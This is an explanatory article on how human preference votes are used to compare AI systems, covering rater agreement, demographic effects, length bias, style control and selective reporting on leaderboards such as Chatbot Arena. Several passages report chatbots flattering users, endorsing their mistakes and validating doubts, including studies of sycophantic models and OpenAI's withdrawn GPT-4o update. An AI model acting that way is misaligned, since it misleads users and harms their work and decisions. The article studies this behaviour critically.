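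Ties can also make raters seem more divided than they are if a study reports only how often they agree exactly. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared AI-generated research ideas, two human annotators gave the same answer 44% of the time but named opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other named a winner. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for exact agreement ran from 30% to 58%.

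Researchers can detect carelessness by including pairs with a known answer and by asking the same person about some pairs again. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which annotators rated how similar two responses were, included pairs of identical responses and repeated other pairs after a substantial delay with the order reversed. The delay makes it harder to remember the first answer, and reversing the order exposes people who choose by position.

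### What can a 65% win rate mean?

Suppose A wins 65% of decisive judgments. Every rater may be unsure and choose A with 65% probability each time. Or 65% of raters may always choose A while the rest always choose B. Raters may also be consistent but prefer A on 65% of the prompts and B on the others.

If each person judges one pair, these three situations produce the same result. With 32 decisive judgments per rater, as in the invented example, they start to look different:

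| Situation | Same answer when a rater sees the same pair again | Individual raters' win rates for A |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater chooses A 65% of the time | 54.5% | mostly within 17 points of 65% |
| 65% of raters always choose A | 100% | either 100% or 0% |
| Every rater consistently prefers A on 65% of prompts | 100% | close to 65% |

The 54.5% is the chance of choosing A twice (0.65²) plus the chance of choosing B twice (0.35²). A rater's choices across many prompts show whether that person leans towards one system, but only repeating the same pair shows whether individual choices are stable. A study needs both many prompts and repeated pairs to tell the three situations apart.

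The difference matters to a company choosing between A and B. If everyone is unsure, the company can switch to A without upsetting them. If 35% of customers always prefer B, switching would make the product worse for them. If the preference depends on the prompt, it could use A for some tasks and B for others.

Raters often disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use stored information about their users, ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and fell to 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Ignoring ties, a rater who has an 80% chance of picking the same favourite each time would repeat their choice 68% of the time. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that much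 of the disagreement between people may come from each person's own inconsistency.

### Do trained designers share a taste?

Experts do not always agree as much as Chakrabarty's writers did. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) analysed 20 professional designers' judgments of AI-generated app screens, apparently the same judgments used in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*. The designers had to choose a winner and say whether it was better or much better. Two designers picked the same winner 62.4% of the time on average, and Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.25.

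Agreement among designers was 72% for forms, which tend to have one clear main action, but only 54–57% for login pages, camera screens and a few other kinds of screen. To find out why designers disagreed, Peng and colleagues asked 13 of them to explain their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some preferred sparse layouts and others dense ones. They also differed over dark and light themes, decorative images and how prominent the main button should be.

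The designers wrote these reasons after making their choices, and people can usually find a reason even for a choice that was close to a guess. The reasons may therefore not reflect real differences in taste, although they sound as if they do. We also can't tell from the agreement figure whether the designers had different tastes or chose inconsistently. If all the designers had the same taste but picked the better screen only 75% of the time, two of them would agree on 62.5% of pairs. The figure would be the same if every designer was consistent and each pair split them 75 to 25.

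Haste may also have contributed to the designers' disagreement. The task took about 90 minutes, or nine seconds per pair, and three-quarters of the answers expressed only the weaker preference. If the designers were as inconsistent as the ten participants in the memory study, who repeated 68% of their choices, most of their disagreement would be noise. This comparison is rough because the tasks were very different.

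The best evidence for stable personal taste comes from Peng and colleagues, who trained a separate model on each designer's choices and tested it on pairs it had not seen. These models predicted the designer's choice 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on everyone's choices, which had about 20 times as much data. Random errors would not help predict a designer's other choices, so the designers probably do have personal tastes. But the gain is under three percentage points, and both kinds of model did only modestly better than chance. The dataset has no repeated judgments, so it cannot be used to measure how much of the disagreement came from each designer's own uncertainty.

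*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) seems to report the opposite for experts judging aesthetics. The correlation between each expert's ranking, derived from pairwise choices, and the group's consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92. But a ranking combines many judgments, so random errors partly cancel out, and raters who often disagree on single pairs can still produce similar rankings. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they appear to.

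### Do demographic groups prefer different systems?

The largest study of this question is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They work for Prolific, a company that sells access to participants and so benefits from evidence that the choice of participants matters. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots and chose a winner or a tie on five questions.

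The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with ties, in which each chatbot's strength could vary with the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. They then weighted each group by its share of the population in census data, a method called post-stratification. This keeps a group from having too much influence just because many of its members took part.

Age made the largest difference to the rankings. Among 28 chatbots, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did better with older people.

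Some movement in rank is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise affects all three kinds of group, so the larger shift with age is harder to dismiss. It is less clear that age changes taste, because participants chose their own topics. Younger and older people may have preferred different chatbots because they asked about different things. The reason may not matter to a company choosing a chatbot for older customers, but a researcher testing whether age changes taste would have to show both groups the same conversations.

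Wide recruitment also doesn't guarantee enough data on every group. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a later set of HUMAINE votes on 15 models. One ethnic group had 14,266 votes and another had 1,392. The smaller group's total works out to about 13 votes for each possible pair of models, far too few to tell similar models apart.

Preferences also depend on much besides age, ethnicity and politics. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco) found that preferences between AI answers to personal dilemmas varied with people's empathy as well as their demographic background. Census weights can't correct for traits the census doesn't record, or for how people who take paid online studies differ from others with the same demographics.

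### Whom can a small panel speak for?

A study that uses a handful of colleagues as raters describes those colleagues' preferences. That may be enough to catch an obvious defect or choose a tool for the team, but colleagues probably share habits and expectations that customers don't. Adding more prompts doesn't fix this. Suppose 65% of customers always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. If a company drew ten customers at random, a majority of them would prefer B about 9% of the time, and they would split evenly another 15% of the time. Asking those ten people about a thousand prompts wouldn't change the result. Colleagues aren't even a random sample of customers, and a confidence interval doesn't account for that.

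Crowd workers' preferences can represent those of people on the same platform who meet the same entry rules. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their college-educated readers as broadly representative of people who buy books, which matters for their argument that AI imitations could harm authors' sales. But the entry rules did not require anyone to buy literary fiction. Readers who already love Han Kang's novels might judge an imitation differently, and neither of the study's groups represents them.

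Specialists' preferences can represent those of people with similar training if enough specialists take part. Three designers chosen from the DesignPref group, for example, could easily reach a different verdict from another three. The 28 writers were aged 25 to 35, lived in the US and judged work by others from the same kind of programme. Their preference for human writing over AI writing produced by prompting alone may partly reflect what those programmes teach. Editors or older novelists might share it, but the study cannot show whether they do.

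Experts are the right judges when ordinary users can't see the faults that matter, such as a flawed legal clause or an unsafe medical recommendation, or when the experts' approval decides what happens, as when an editor accepts a story. General readers are better judges of what the public enjoys, however little they agree with one another. Chakrabarty and Dhillon take the experts' higher agreement as a reason to recruit experts to judge writing. Higher agreement does make a small panel's verdict easier to reproduce, but it shows only that the experts share a standard, which readers may not share.

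## Does the preferred output have higher quality?

A win rate shows which output raters liked more. It takes separate evidence to show that the output is also better by some stated standard, such as accuracy, or that it will serve users better over time, though readers often infer both from the win rate. The table applies these claims to two chatbots, A and B, that help students fix faulty code.

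| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raters liked A more | a blinded comparison in random order | students choose A's answers more often than B's |
| A is better by a stated standard | a check that does not depend on the votes, such as an answer key, a test or an expert review | code that students fix with A's help passes more tests |
| A serves users better over time | later outcomes for people randomly assigned to A or B | after a term with A, students write better code without help |

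What raters seem to like depends on the question they are asked. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with matched real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons, yet preferred it in 60.4%. They answered both questions on the same screen, so their response to one may have influenced their response to the other.

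### Do correct answers win?

Mathematics is a fairly clean test because many problems have one right answer. Jung, Lee and colleagues (*Who Defines "Best"?*, 2026) analysed votes that visitors to LMArena cast between April and July 2025. They found 2,773 maths prompts with a definite answer, had two AI models grade the responses, and kept the 2,143 pairs on which the graders agreed.

In 23% of these pairs, only one response was correct, and voters picked it 74% of the time. The other 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer. Voters made mistakes on problems that need precise calculation, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. They may pick the correct response less often on maths in general, because dropping the pairs on which the graders disagreed probably removed some of the hardest problems.

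Both responses were correct in 67% of the pairs, and voters named a winner in 56% of those. Voters therefore chose between two correct answers in about 800 pairs, compared with about 490 pairs in which only one answer was correct. A win rate based on these votes depends heavily on factors other than correctness. Voters may have had good reasons for their choices, since one correct answer can explain its steps better than another. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the choices, because the researchers' AI model tagged 50% of the winning responses as concise and 48% as elaborate.

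When answers are harder to check, raters may see no difference in accuracy. The annotators in *PRIMEAPE* called a tie on truthfulness in 72.4% of comparisons but on overall quality in only 13.8%, so their overall choices must often have rested on something other than perceived differences in truthfulness. Many of the pairs tied on truthfulness were probably equally accurate, especially as the guidelines excluded examples that needed extensive fact-checking. But a tie can also mean that the annotator missed an error.

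### Do people do better work with the AI they prefer?

Users can fail to notice that a chatbot is making their work worse. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates tried to fix two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. For one program, each student used a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken beliefs, and for the other, a chatbot that tended to correct them. On average, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeing one. They rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

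Twenty-four people are too few to establish that the ratings were equal. Both chatbots also received a list of the student's likely misconceptions, written by another AI model with access to the solutions. An ordinary chatbot would have less information about the student's mistakes, so it might correct fewer of them. Still, the difference in performance was large, and the students' ratings did not reflect it.

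An AI system that resists false claims may lose approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to agree gently, one to agree almost always, and one given no special instructions. Each version answered factual questions while a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy topics with one of the versions.

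| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Findings from the discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | lowest satisfaction, averaging 3.76 out of 5 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | highest satisfaction, averaging 4.41 |
| Gentle agreement | 44.7% | no significant difference from the version without instructions |
| Strong agreement | 8.7% | no significant difference from the version without instructions |

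These results do not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the discussions were about matters such as a four-day working week, where no answer could be shown to be right. The accuracy-first instructions may also have made the model sound colder, and Naveed and Fain did not separate the effect of its tone from that of its willingness to disagree.

Another 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. For the accuracy-first version, the 95% interval for the difference from the version without instructions ran from −0.13 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Emails improved by an average of only 0.30 points from first to final draft, so the study could have missed a difference half that size.

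Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people use one of six AI models on three tasks. Before they started, a web page described their model either accurately or as a stronger or weaker model. The quality of the finished work, graded by AI, depended on the real model and not on the description. Changes in people's impressions of their model were predicted by whether it had met their expectations and how much their confidence in working with it had grown, but not by the quality of their work.

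The researchers conclude that preference data, including the votes behind public leaderboards, reflect how well people's expectations were managed at least as much as they reflect the model itself. This conclusion is too strong for blinded comparisons, because raters who don't know which model they are judging can't compare it with how it was described. The measure also makes this result more likely, because a person who starts with a low opinion has more room to be pleasantly surprised, whatever the quality of the work.

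*The RealHumanEval*, an earlier study by Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), found a similar gap among 243 programmers, who worked for 35 minutes either without AI or with one of seven models. Models with higher benchmark scores generally helped people finish tasks faster. How often programmers accepted a model's suggestions or copied its code correlated with how helpful they found the model, but not necessarily with how well they performed. With only seven models, split between autocomplete and chat, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

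All four studies measured approval through ratings or behaviour rather than blinded pairwise votes. They show that higher approval does not always accompany better performance, but not how often a pairwise vote would pick the less useful system.

### Length, formatting, confidence and agreement

The PRIMEAPE annotators chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. That figure alone does not show a bias towards length, because the longer response may often have been better. Suppose it was better in 70% of pairs, and that annotators paid no attention to length and picked the better response 75% of the time. They would choose the longer response in

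0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60%

of comparisons. If the longer response was better in only half of the pairs, the same 60% would mean that length had swayed them. If it was better in 90%, unbiased annotators would have chosen it 70% of the time, and 60% would suggest a bias against length.

The AI judges in the same study chose the longer response more often than the human annotators did, in 64.9% of comparisons. For overall quality, the gap between AI judges and people was close to zero when the two responses had similar lengths, but it reached 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. These results don't show whether the AI judges or the annotators were right.

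Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined 29,347 chatbot responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. They compared responses to the same prompt and adjusted for the model and the position on the screen. Of the 12 features they measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.1 points lower.

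People also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. They may have been right, since a longer response has room for more facts, or they may have taken length as a sign of knowledge. Some of the results suggest that raters had good reasons to prefer longer responses. Length affected ratings more when the prompt was long, and a detailed request may need a detailed answer. It affected ratings less among people who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations, as we would expect if ratings reflect what people want.

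The median response in these data had only 57 words. Raters may value extra length less now that many chatbots write much longer answers.

A confident tone and agreement with the user can also raise ratings. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overestimated how factual assertive responses were, and other research in which people preferred responses that agreed with them. Misplaced confidence does more harm than length because it discourages readers from checking. An answer's stated confidence should match the facts rather than always be low, because readers need to know when the evidence is strong.

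### Can statistics remove the effect of style?

Researchers can adjust a win rate for style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model, much as they adjust for position:

ln [ P(A wins) / P(B wins) ] = ln s_A − ln s_B + βd

Here d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and β is the estimated effect of length on the log-odds. Further terms can account for headings, lists or other features. This method is called *style control*, and Arena (formerly LMArena) uses it in its rankings.

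Suppose A wins 65% of decisive judgments, a log-odds of 0.62, and the typical difference in length accounts for 0.40 of that 0.62. That leaves 0.22, so the model predicts that A would win about 55% of the time if both answers were equally long.

Controlling for length doesn't show whether the ten points it removed were bias. One system may write longer answers because it repeats the question and adds a summary, while another may do so because it mentions a deadline that its rival left out. Word count doesn't distinguish between the two, so the adjustment removes the unfair advantage of padding but also penalizes useful detail.

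The adjusted and plain rates are therefore useful for different decisions. A company that will display answers in a small box may want the adjusted rate, which estimates which system would win at equal length. A company that will show answers at their original length should care more about the plain rate, along with evidence on whether the extra text is useful. Studies can easily report both rates.

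Style control also needs enough variation in the data. If A's answers are always about 200 words longer than B's, researchers comparing only these two systems cannot separate the effect of length from the difference in strength. They can estimate β from votes on many other systems, but must then assume that extra words have the same effect in their own study.

The estimated effect of length can also depend heavily on which responses are compared. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, a longer response gained 5.6 points at first, but only 1.8 when people went on to compare two responses from the same model. The same-model comparisons came later in the conversation, so using the same model may not be the only reason for the smaller gain.

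To separate padding from useful detail more directly, researchers can add sentences that only repeat what an answer already says, then ask raters to compare the padded version with the original. If raters prefer the padded version, they are rewarding length itself or the impression it gives. This test works only if the editing adds no substance, and the rewriting in JudgmentBench may have added some.

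### Equal ratings, unequal preference

People can agree equally with the individual answers in two sets and still prefer one set overall. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) compared human and AI notes on seven short stories about people with disabilities. Each set identified phrases that demean disabled people, explained the problem and suggested a correction. GPT-4o wrote the AI notes, and the human notes combined contributions from members of the disability community.

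Just over 100 other members of that community read both sets in random order, believing that AI had produced both. When they judged the notes sentence by sentence, they agreed with the human and AI notes equally often, 72.3% of the time. But 43.9% preferred the AI notes overall, 23.4% preferred the human ones and 32.7% had no preference.

These percentages match 47, 25 and 35 people out of 107. Of the 72 who expressed a preference, 65% chose the AI notes. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0011 for the difference, from a test that treats the two shares as coming from separate groups. A direct test of 47 against 25 gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is still good evidence of a preference.

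Smith and colleagues suggest that people liked the AI's consistency and layout. The AI notes used a neutral tone and organised general comments into bullet points, each with an explanation and an alternative. The human notes were more assertive, and their general comments read like an essay. A clear layout is an advantage in a writing tool, so the overall preference is not necessarily a mistake.

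The human notes may also have been at a disadvantage because of how the researchers compiled them. The researchers had GPT-4o summarize several people's comments, then edited the summaries to restore the original wording and kept conflicting points instead of choosing between them. The combined text is likely to read less smoothly than one by a single author, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer GPT-4o's notes to those of one skilled human editor.

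Participants rated only the sentences that the notes had flagged, so their agreement did not measure what the notes had missed. Notes that flagged only a few obvious phrases could score very well. Equal agreement therefore does not establish that the two sets of notes were equally good at finding ableist language.

### Approval now and benefit later

People may like a flattering answer even when it serves them badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single interaction with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others. In the 2025 preprint, participants rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality. The experiments measured what people were willing to do, not how their relationships fared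 months later.

People may also choose flattery after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with 33% expected by chance. These participants were especially likely to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If participants had been asked to choose the most useful AI instead, a different one might have won.

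OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which it began releasing on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw four days later. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use seemed favourable. OpenAI's other tests also generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

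Among other changes in the update, OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It then used the same kind of rating to help decide whether the update was good. If people tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings will make a model agree more, and a test based on their ratings will count that as an improvement.

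In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither statement gives figures for the user tests or shows that the same users later changed their minds. The episode shows that favourable short-term results can miss a serious fault, but not how often this happens. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would not fully solve the problem, because someone can enjoy flattery for years.

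### When preference is the standard

For matters of taste, there may be no standard of quality beyond preference itself. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of naming a baby, where no objective order of quality exists. If parents prefer one name after thinking it over, it makes little sense to say that another was really better. The same can be true of a poster's colours or the tone of a birthday message.

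The effect of style on preferences is not always a bias. If people enjoy a warm tone, warmth is part of what makes a birthday message good, and removing its effect from the win rate would remove some of the quality the study was meant to measure.

The reply is strongest when the preference is informed and belongs to the people who will live with the result. Parents might change their minds about a name if they learn that it is an insult in a relative's language. A visitor may admire a web page for ten seconds but find it tiring after an hour. Many tasks also mix taste with requirements that don't depend on taste, such as whether a page's payment button works.

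### What a short comparison misses

Most comparisons show one answer to one request. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that GDPval and two similar benchmarks leave out the back-and-forth that real work often needs to settle goals and give feedback. A system that asks a sensible question before starting would probably lose such a comparison to one that guessed what the client wanted. Brand and Burnham also note that little is known about what helps GDPval's experts judge as a paying customer would, rather than by superficial features.

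Small studies can easily miss rare failures. If a system gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 200, a study with 40 prompts has only an 18% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require about 600 prompts. Even when a dangerous answer does appear, a loss over a wrong drug dose lowers the win rate by the same amount as a loss over a slightly dull paragraph.

A win rate also doesn't measure variety. A system that suggests the same appealing baby name to every parent could win every comparison, because no rater sees what it suggested to other parents. To measure variety, researchers need to generate several outputs per prompt and compare them with one another, or show raters whole sets of outputs.

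### Adding a second measure

A small study can add a fact check with little extra work. Someone who knows the subject marks serious errors in each answer without knowing where it came from or how raters voted. The researchers can then report the win rate separately for pairs in which neither answer has a serious error and pairs in which only one does. If raters often choose the answer with the error, the overall win rate is a poor guide to accuracy.

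A study may have few informative pairs, meaning those in which only one answer is correct. If these made up 23% of pairs, as in the LMArena maths votes, a study with 40 prompts would have about nine. Researchers can create more by planting an error in a correct answer and asking raters to compare the two versions. This directly tests whether raters notice that kind of error, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

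To show that a system helps people do something, a study should measure whether they can do it. Researchers can randomly assign people to a system and count how many tests their code passes, or measure how much they remember a week later. Such a study usually needs more people and time than a preference study, so it makes sense to measure one important outcome well. If the claim is that people learned something, they should also do part of the task without AI.

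A study can report preference and error rates separately instead of combining them into one score. Suppose raters prefer A in 62% of decisive judgments, but a blind check finds serious errors in 9% of A's answers and 4% of B's. A novelist looking for ideas might reasonably choose A, but a pharmacist, for whom errors matter more, should probably choose B.

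## How does selective reporting distort a result, and does a larger vote cure it?

Even with blinded raters and a randomised order, a developer can publish a misleading win rate by running several comparisons and reporting only the most favourable one. Honest researchers can distort the result in a similar way without noticing, if they decide how to analyse the data after seeing which system is ahead.

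### Choices made after seeing the votes

Suppose two systems are equally good, and ten raters give 320 independent decisive judgments on 40 prompts, eight per prompt. System A's expected win rate is 50%. If A's developer then drops the five prompts on which A did worst, saying they were unclear, the rate rises to about 54% on average. If the developer also drops the two raters who liked A least, saying they seemed careless, it rises to about 57%. Either exclusion may sound reasonable, and a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell that the developer dropped anything.

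A developer can also choose which rival to report. If it compares its system with five rivals that are just as good, using 100 decisive judgments for each, and reports only the rival it beat most clearly, its reported win rate will average about 56%. Reporting only the best of five criteria has a smaller effect, because answers on different criteria tend to be correlated. Changing the tie rule can alter the win rate without any new data. In the earlier invented example, the same 400 judgments gave win rates from 52% to 72%, depending on how ties were counted.

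### The best of ten equal variants

Developers often finish with several candidate versions of a model and have to pick one. If N variants are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each gets n independent decisive judgments, the best observed win rate is on average

50% + c × 50% / √n

where c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. For ten variants c is 1.54. With 100 judgments each, the standard error is 5 points, so the best variant appears to win about 57.7% of the time.

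| Variants tested | c | Best win rate, 100 judgments each | Best win rate, 1,000 judgments each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 61.2% | 53.6% |

A single variant has about a 3% chance of winning 60 or more of its 100 judgments, which is enough to look significantly better than the baseline at the usual 5% level. Among ten variants, the chance that at least one does so is about 25%.

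Real variants usually differ in quality, so picking the best one also finds a better model. Suppose the true win rates of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 3 points around 50%. The best observed rate would then average 59%, while the true rate of the variant that achieved it would average 52.4%. The developer has chosen sensibly but published an exaggerated win rate. Retesting the chosen variant with new prompts and new judgments would remove the exaggeration and keep the improvement.

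### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that this kind of selection was distorting the public vote on Chatbot Arena. They analysed 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models were on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

The researchers found that some providers could test several unreleased models at once under code names, then publish only the score of the version they released. To identify who owned the anonymous models, they asked each model who had trained it. For January to March 2025, they attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to academic labs. These counts are approximate because models can misreport their origin.

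The researchers then simulated the benefit. The paper's summary box gives a gain of roughly 100 points on Arena's Elo-style scale for ten variants, but the main text and appendix give about 50 points for 20 variants of differing quality. Against an equally strong opponent, a gain of 100 points would raise a model's win rate from 50% to 64%, and a gain of 50 would raise it to 57%. The two gains imply very different spreads in the variants' scores, with a standard deviation of about 65 points for the first and about 27 for the second.

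In one of two live tests, Singh and colleagues also entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names without telling Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising. But a provider could easily gain a few places by entering a model twice and keeping the better score.

In the second test, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, judging by the reported margins. One version was therefore probably better at winning Arena votes, and a provider that chose it would have gained from that difference as well as from luck.

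#### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It calculated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would raise the best score by only about 11 points, and that the bias would fade as new votes arrived. It noted that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and argued that any substantial gain had to come from a better model.

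The two sides are fairly close on identical variants. Singh and colleagues calculate a bias of about 18 points for 50 copies with 3,000 votes each, but they use an approximation that overestimates it. The exact expected maximum is about 14 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 52%.

The paper and LMArena disagree mainly over what to call bias when the variants differ. The paper's appendix has an example in which true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and choosing the best of 50 variants is estimated to add about 56 points. The exact figure is about 47, of which about 43 points come from real differences in how well the variants do with Arena's voters and only about 4 from luck. LMArena is therefore right that fresh votes would remove little of such a gain.

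A model that is better at winning Arena votes may not be better elsewhere, and a rival with only one entry cannot pick the best of several. LMArena answered that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues believe that only some providers knew they could test several variants.

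The Llama 4 release showed how a score can mislead even when the votes are accurate. Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version of the model to the site.

### What Arena has changed since

Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated on 30 April 2026, adopts some of the researchers' proposals but still allows private testing of several variants.

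| Proposal by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the provider sees an unreleased model's results, and it may withdraw the model; tests of public models run to completion |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No cap beyond what the system can handle |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
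| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with more votes for new and leading ones |
| List all retired models | A public list of models retired from voting |

Arena also marks a model's score from anonymous pre-release testing as preliminary until the model has collected "enough" new votes. This covers more cases than the rule LMArena promised in 2025, which would have applied only when a provider tested more than ten models in parallel. However, the promised rule specified 2,000 new votes, while the current policy gives no number.

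The policy also doesn't state whether the final score drops the votes from private testing. If the score kept 3,000 of those votes and added 2,000 new ones, the 14-point bias from 50 identical variants would shrink only to about 9 points. A score based on the new votes alone would not have this bias.

Arena has meanwhile become a large business. Its users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, from selling detailed performance analyses to AI developers and other companies. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Besides collecting preference votes, it now also measures factual accuracy and how well AI agents carry out tasks.

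In November 2026 Arena's home page invited visitors to compare language, image and coding models, and to have AI build web pages, dashboards and games. Voting is still free, but some of the companies in the rankings are also potential or actual customers. This gives Arena a good reason to publish its rules and data, though it isn't evidence that Arena favours those companies. Arena has released its ranking code and a fraction of the votes, so outsiders can check part of the calculation.

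### A second design: SEAL Showdown

*SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Users chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally asks them to compare that model's next answer with another model's. They can decline before seeing either answer. The site hides the models' names until users choose left, right, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation then continues from the winning answer. Users therefore compare models during ordinary use, whereas Arena's visitors come to a page for comparing models.

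The ranking adjusts for differences in length, Markdown formatting and loading time, and for whether an answer came from the model the person was already using. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival won 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. After the adjustments for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

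People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the link. If a model answers better because it spends longer thinking, adjusting for loading time may penalise it for a real improvement.

Scale AI's rules are stricter than Arena's in some respects. The company promised to report each listed model's score for at least 30 days, to give 30 days' notice before removing a model, and to withhold the votes behind the ranking from outsiders. Withholding the votes makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also prevents readers from checking the ranking.

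### What more votes fix

More votes reduce random error. With 100 independent judgments, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points; with 10,000, it is 1 point. A large public vote can therefore distinguish between models that a small study could not, and it can cover hundreds of models.

Collecting more votes does not correct for who takes part. In Showdown's user base, 89% had a college degree and the median age was 31. Suppose a company's customers are evenly split between systems A and B, but voters on a public site prefer A 55% of the time. Ten thousand votes would give an interval from 54% to 56%, which excludes the customers' actual 50%. A random sample of customers giving 100 independent judgments would have a typical error of 5 points, the same size as the public vote's bias. A larger sample of customers would be more accurate than the public vote, however many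 people voted on the site.

The prompts can also be unrepresentative. Singh and colleagues cite a set of 33,000 Arena conversations in which dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer. Prompts also recur, which helps developers who have seen earlier ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts in their data from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 41 fully open-source models together received about 9%.

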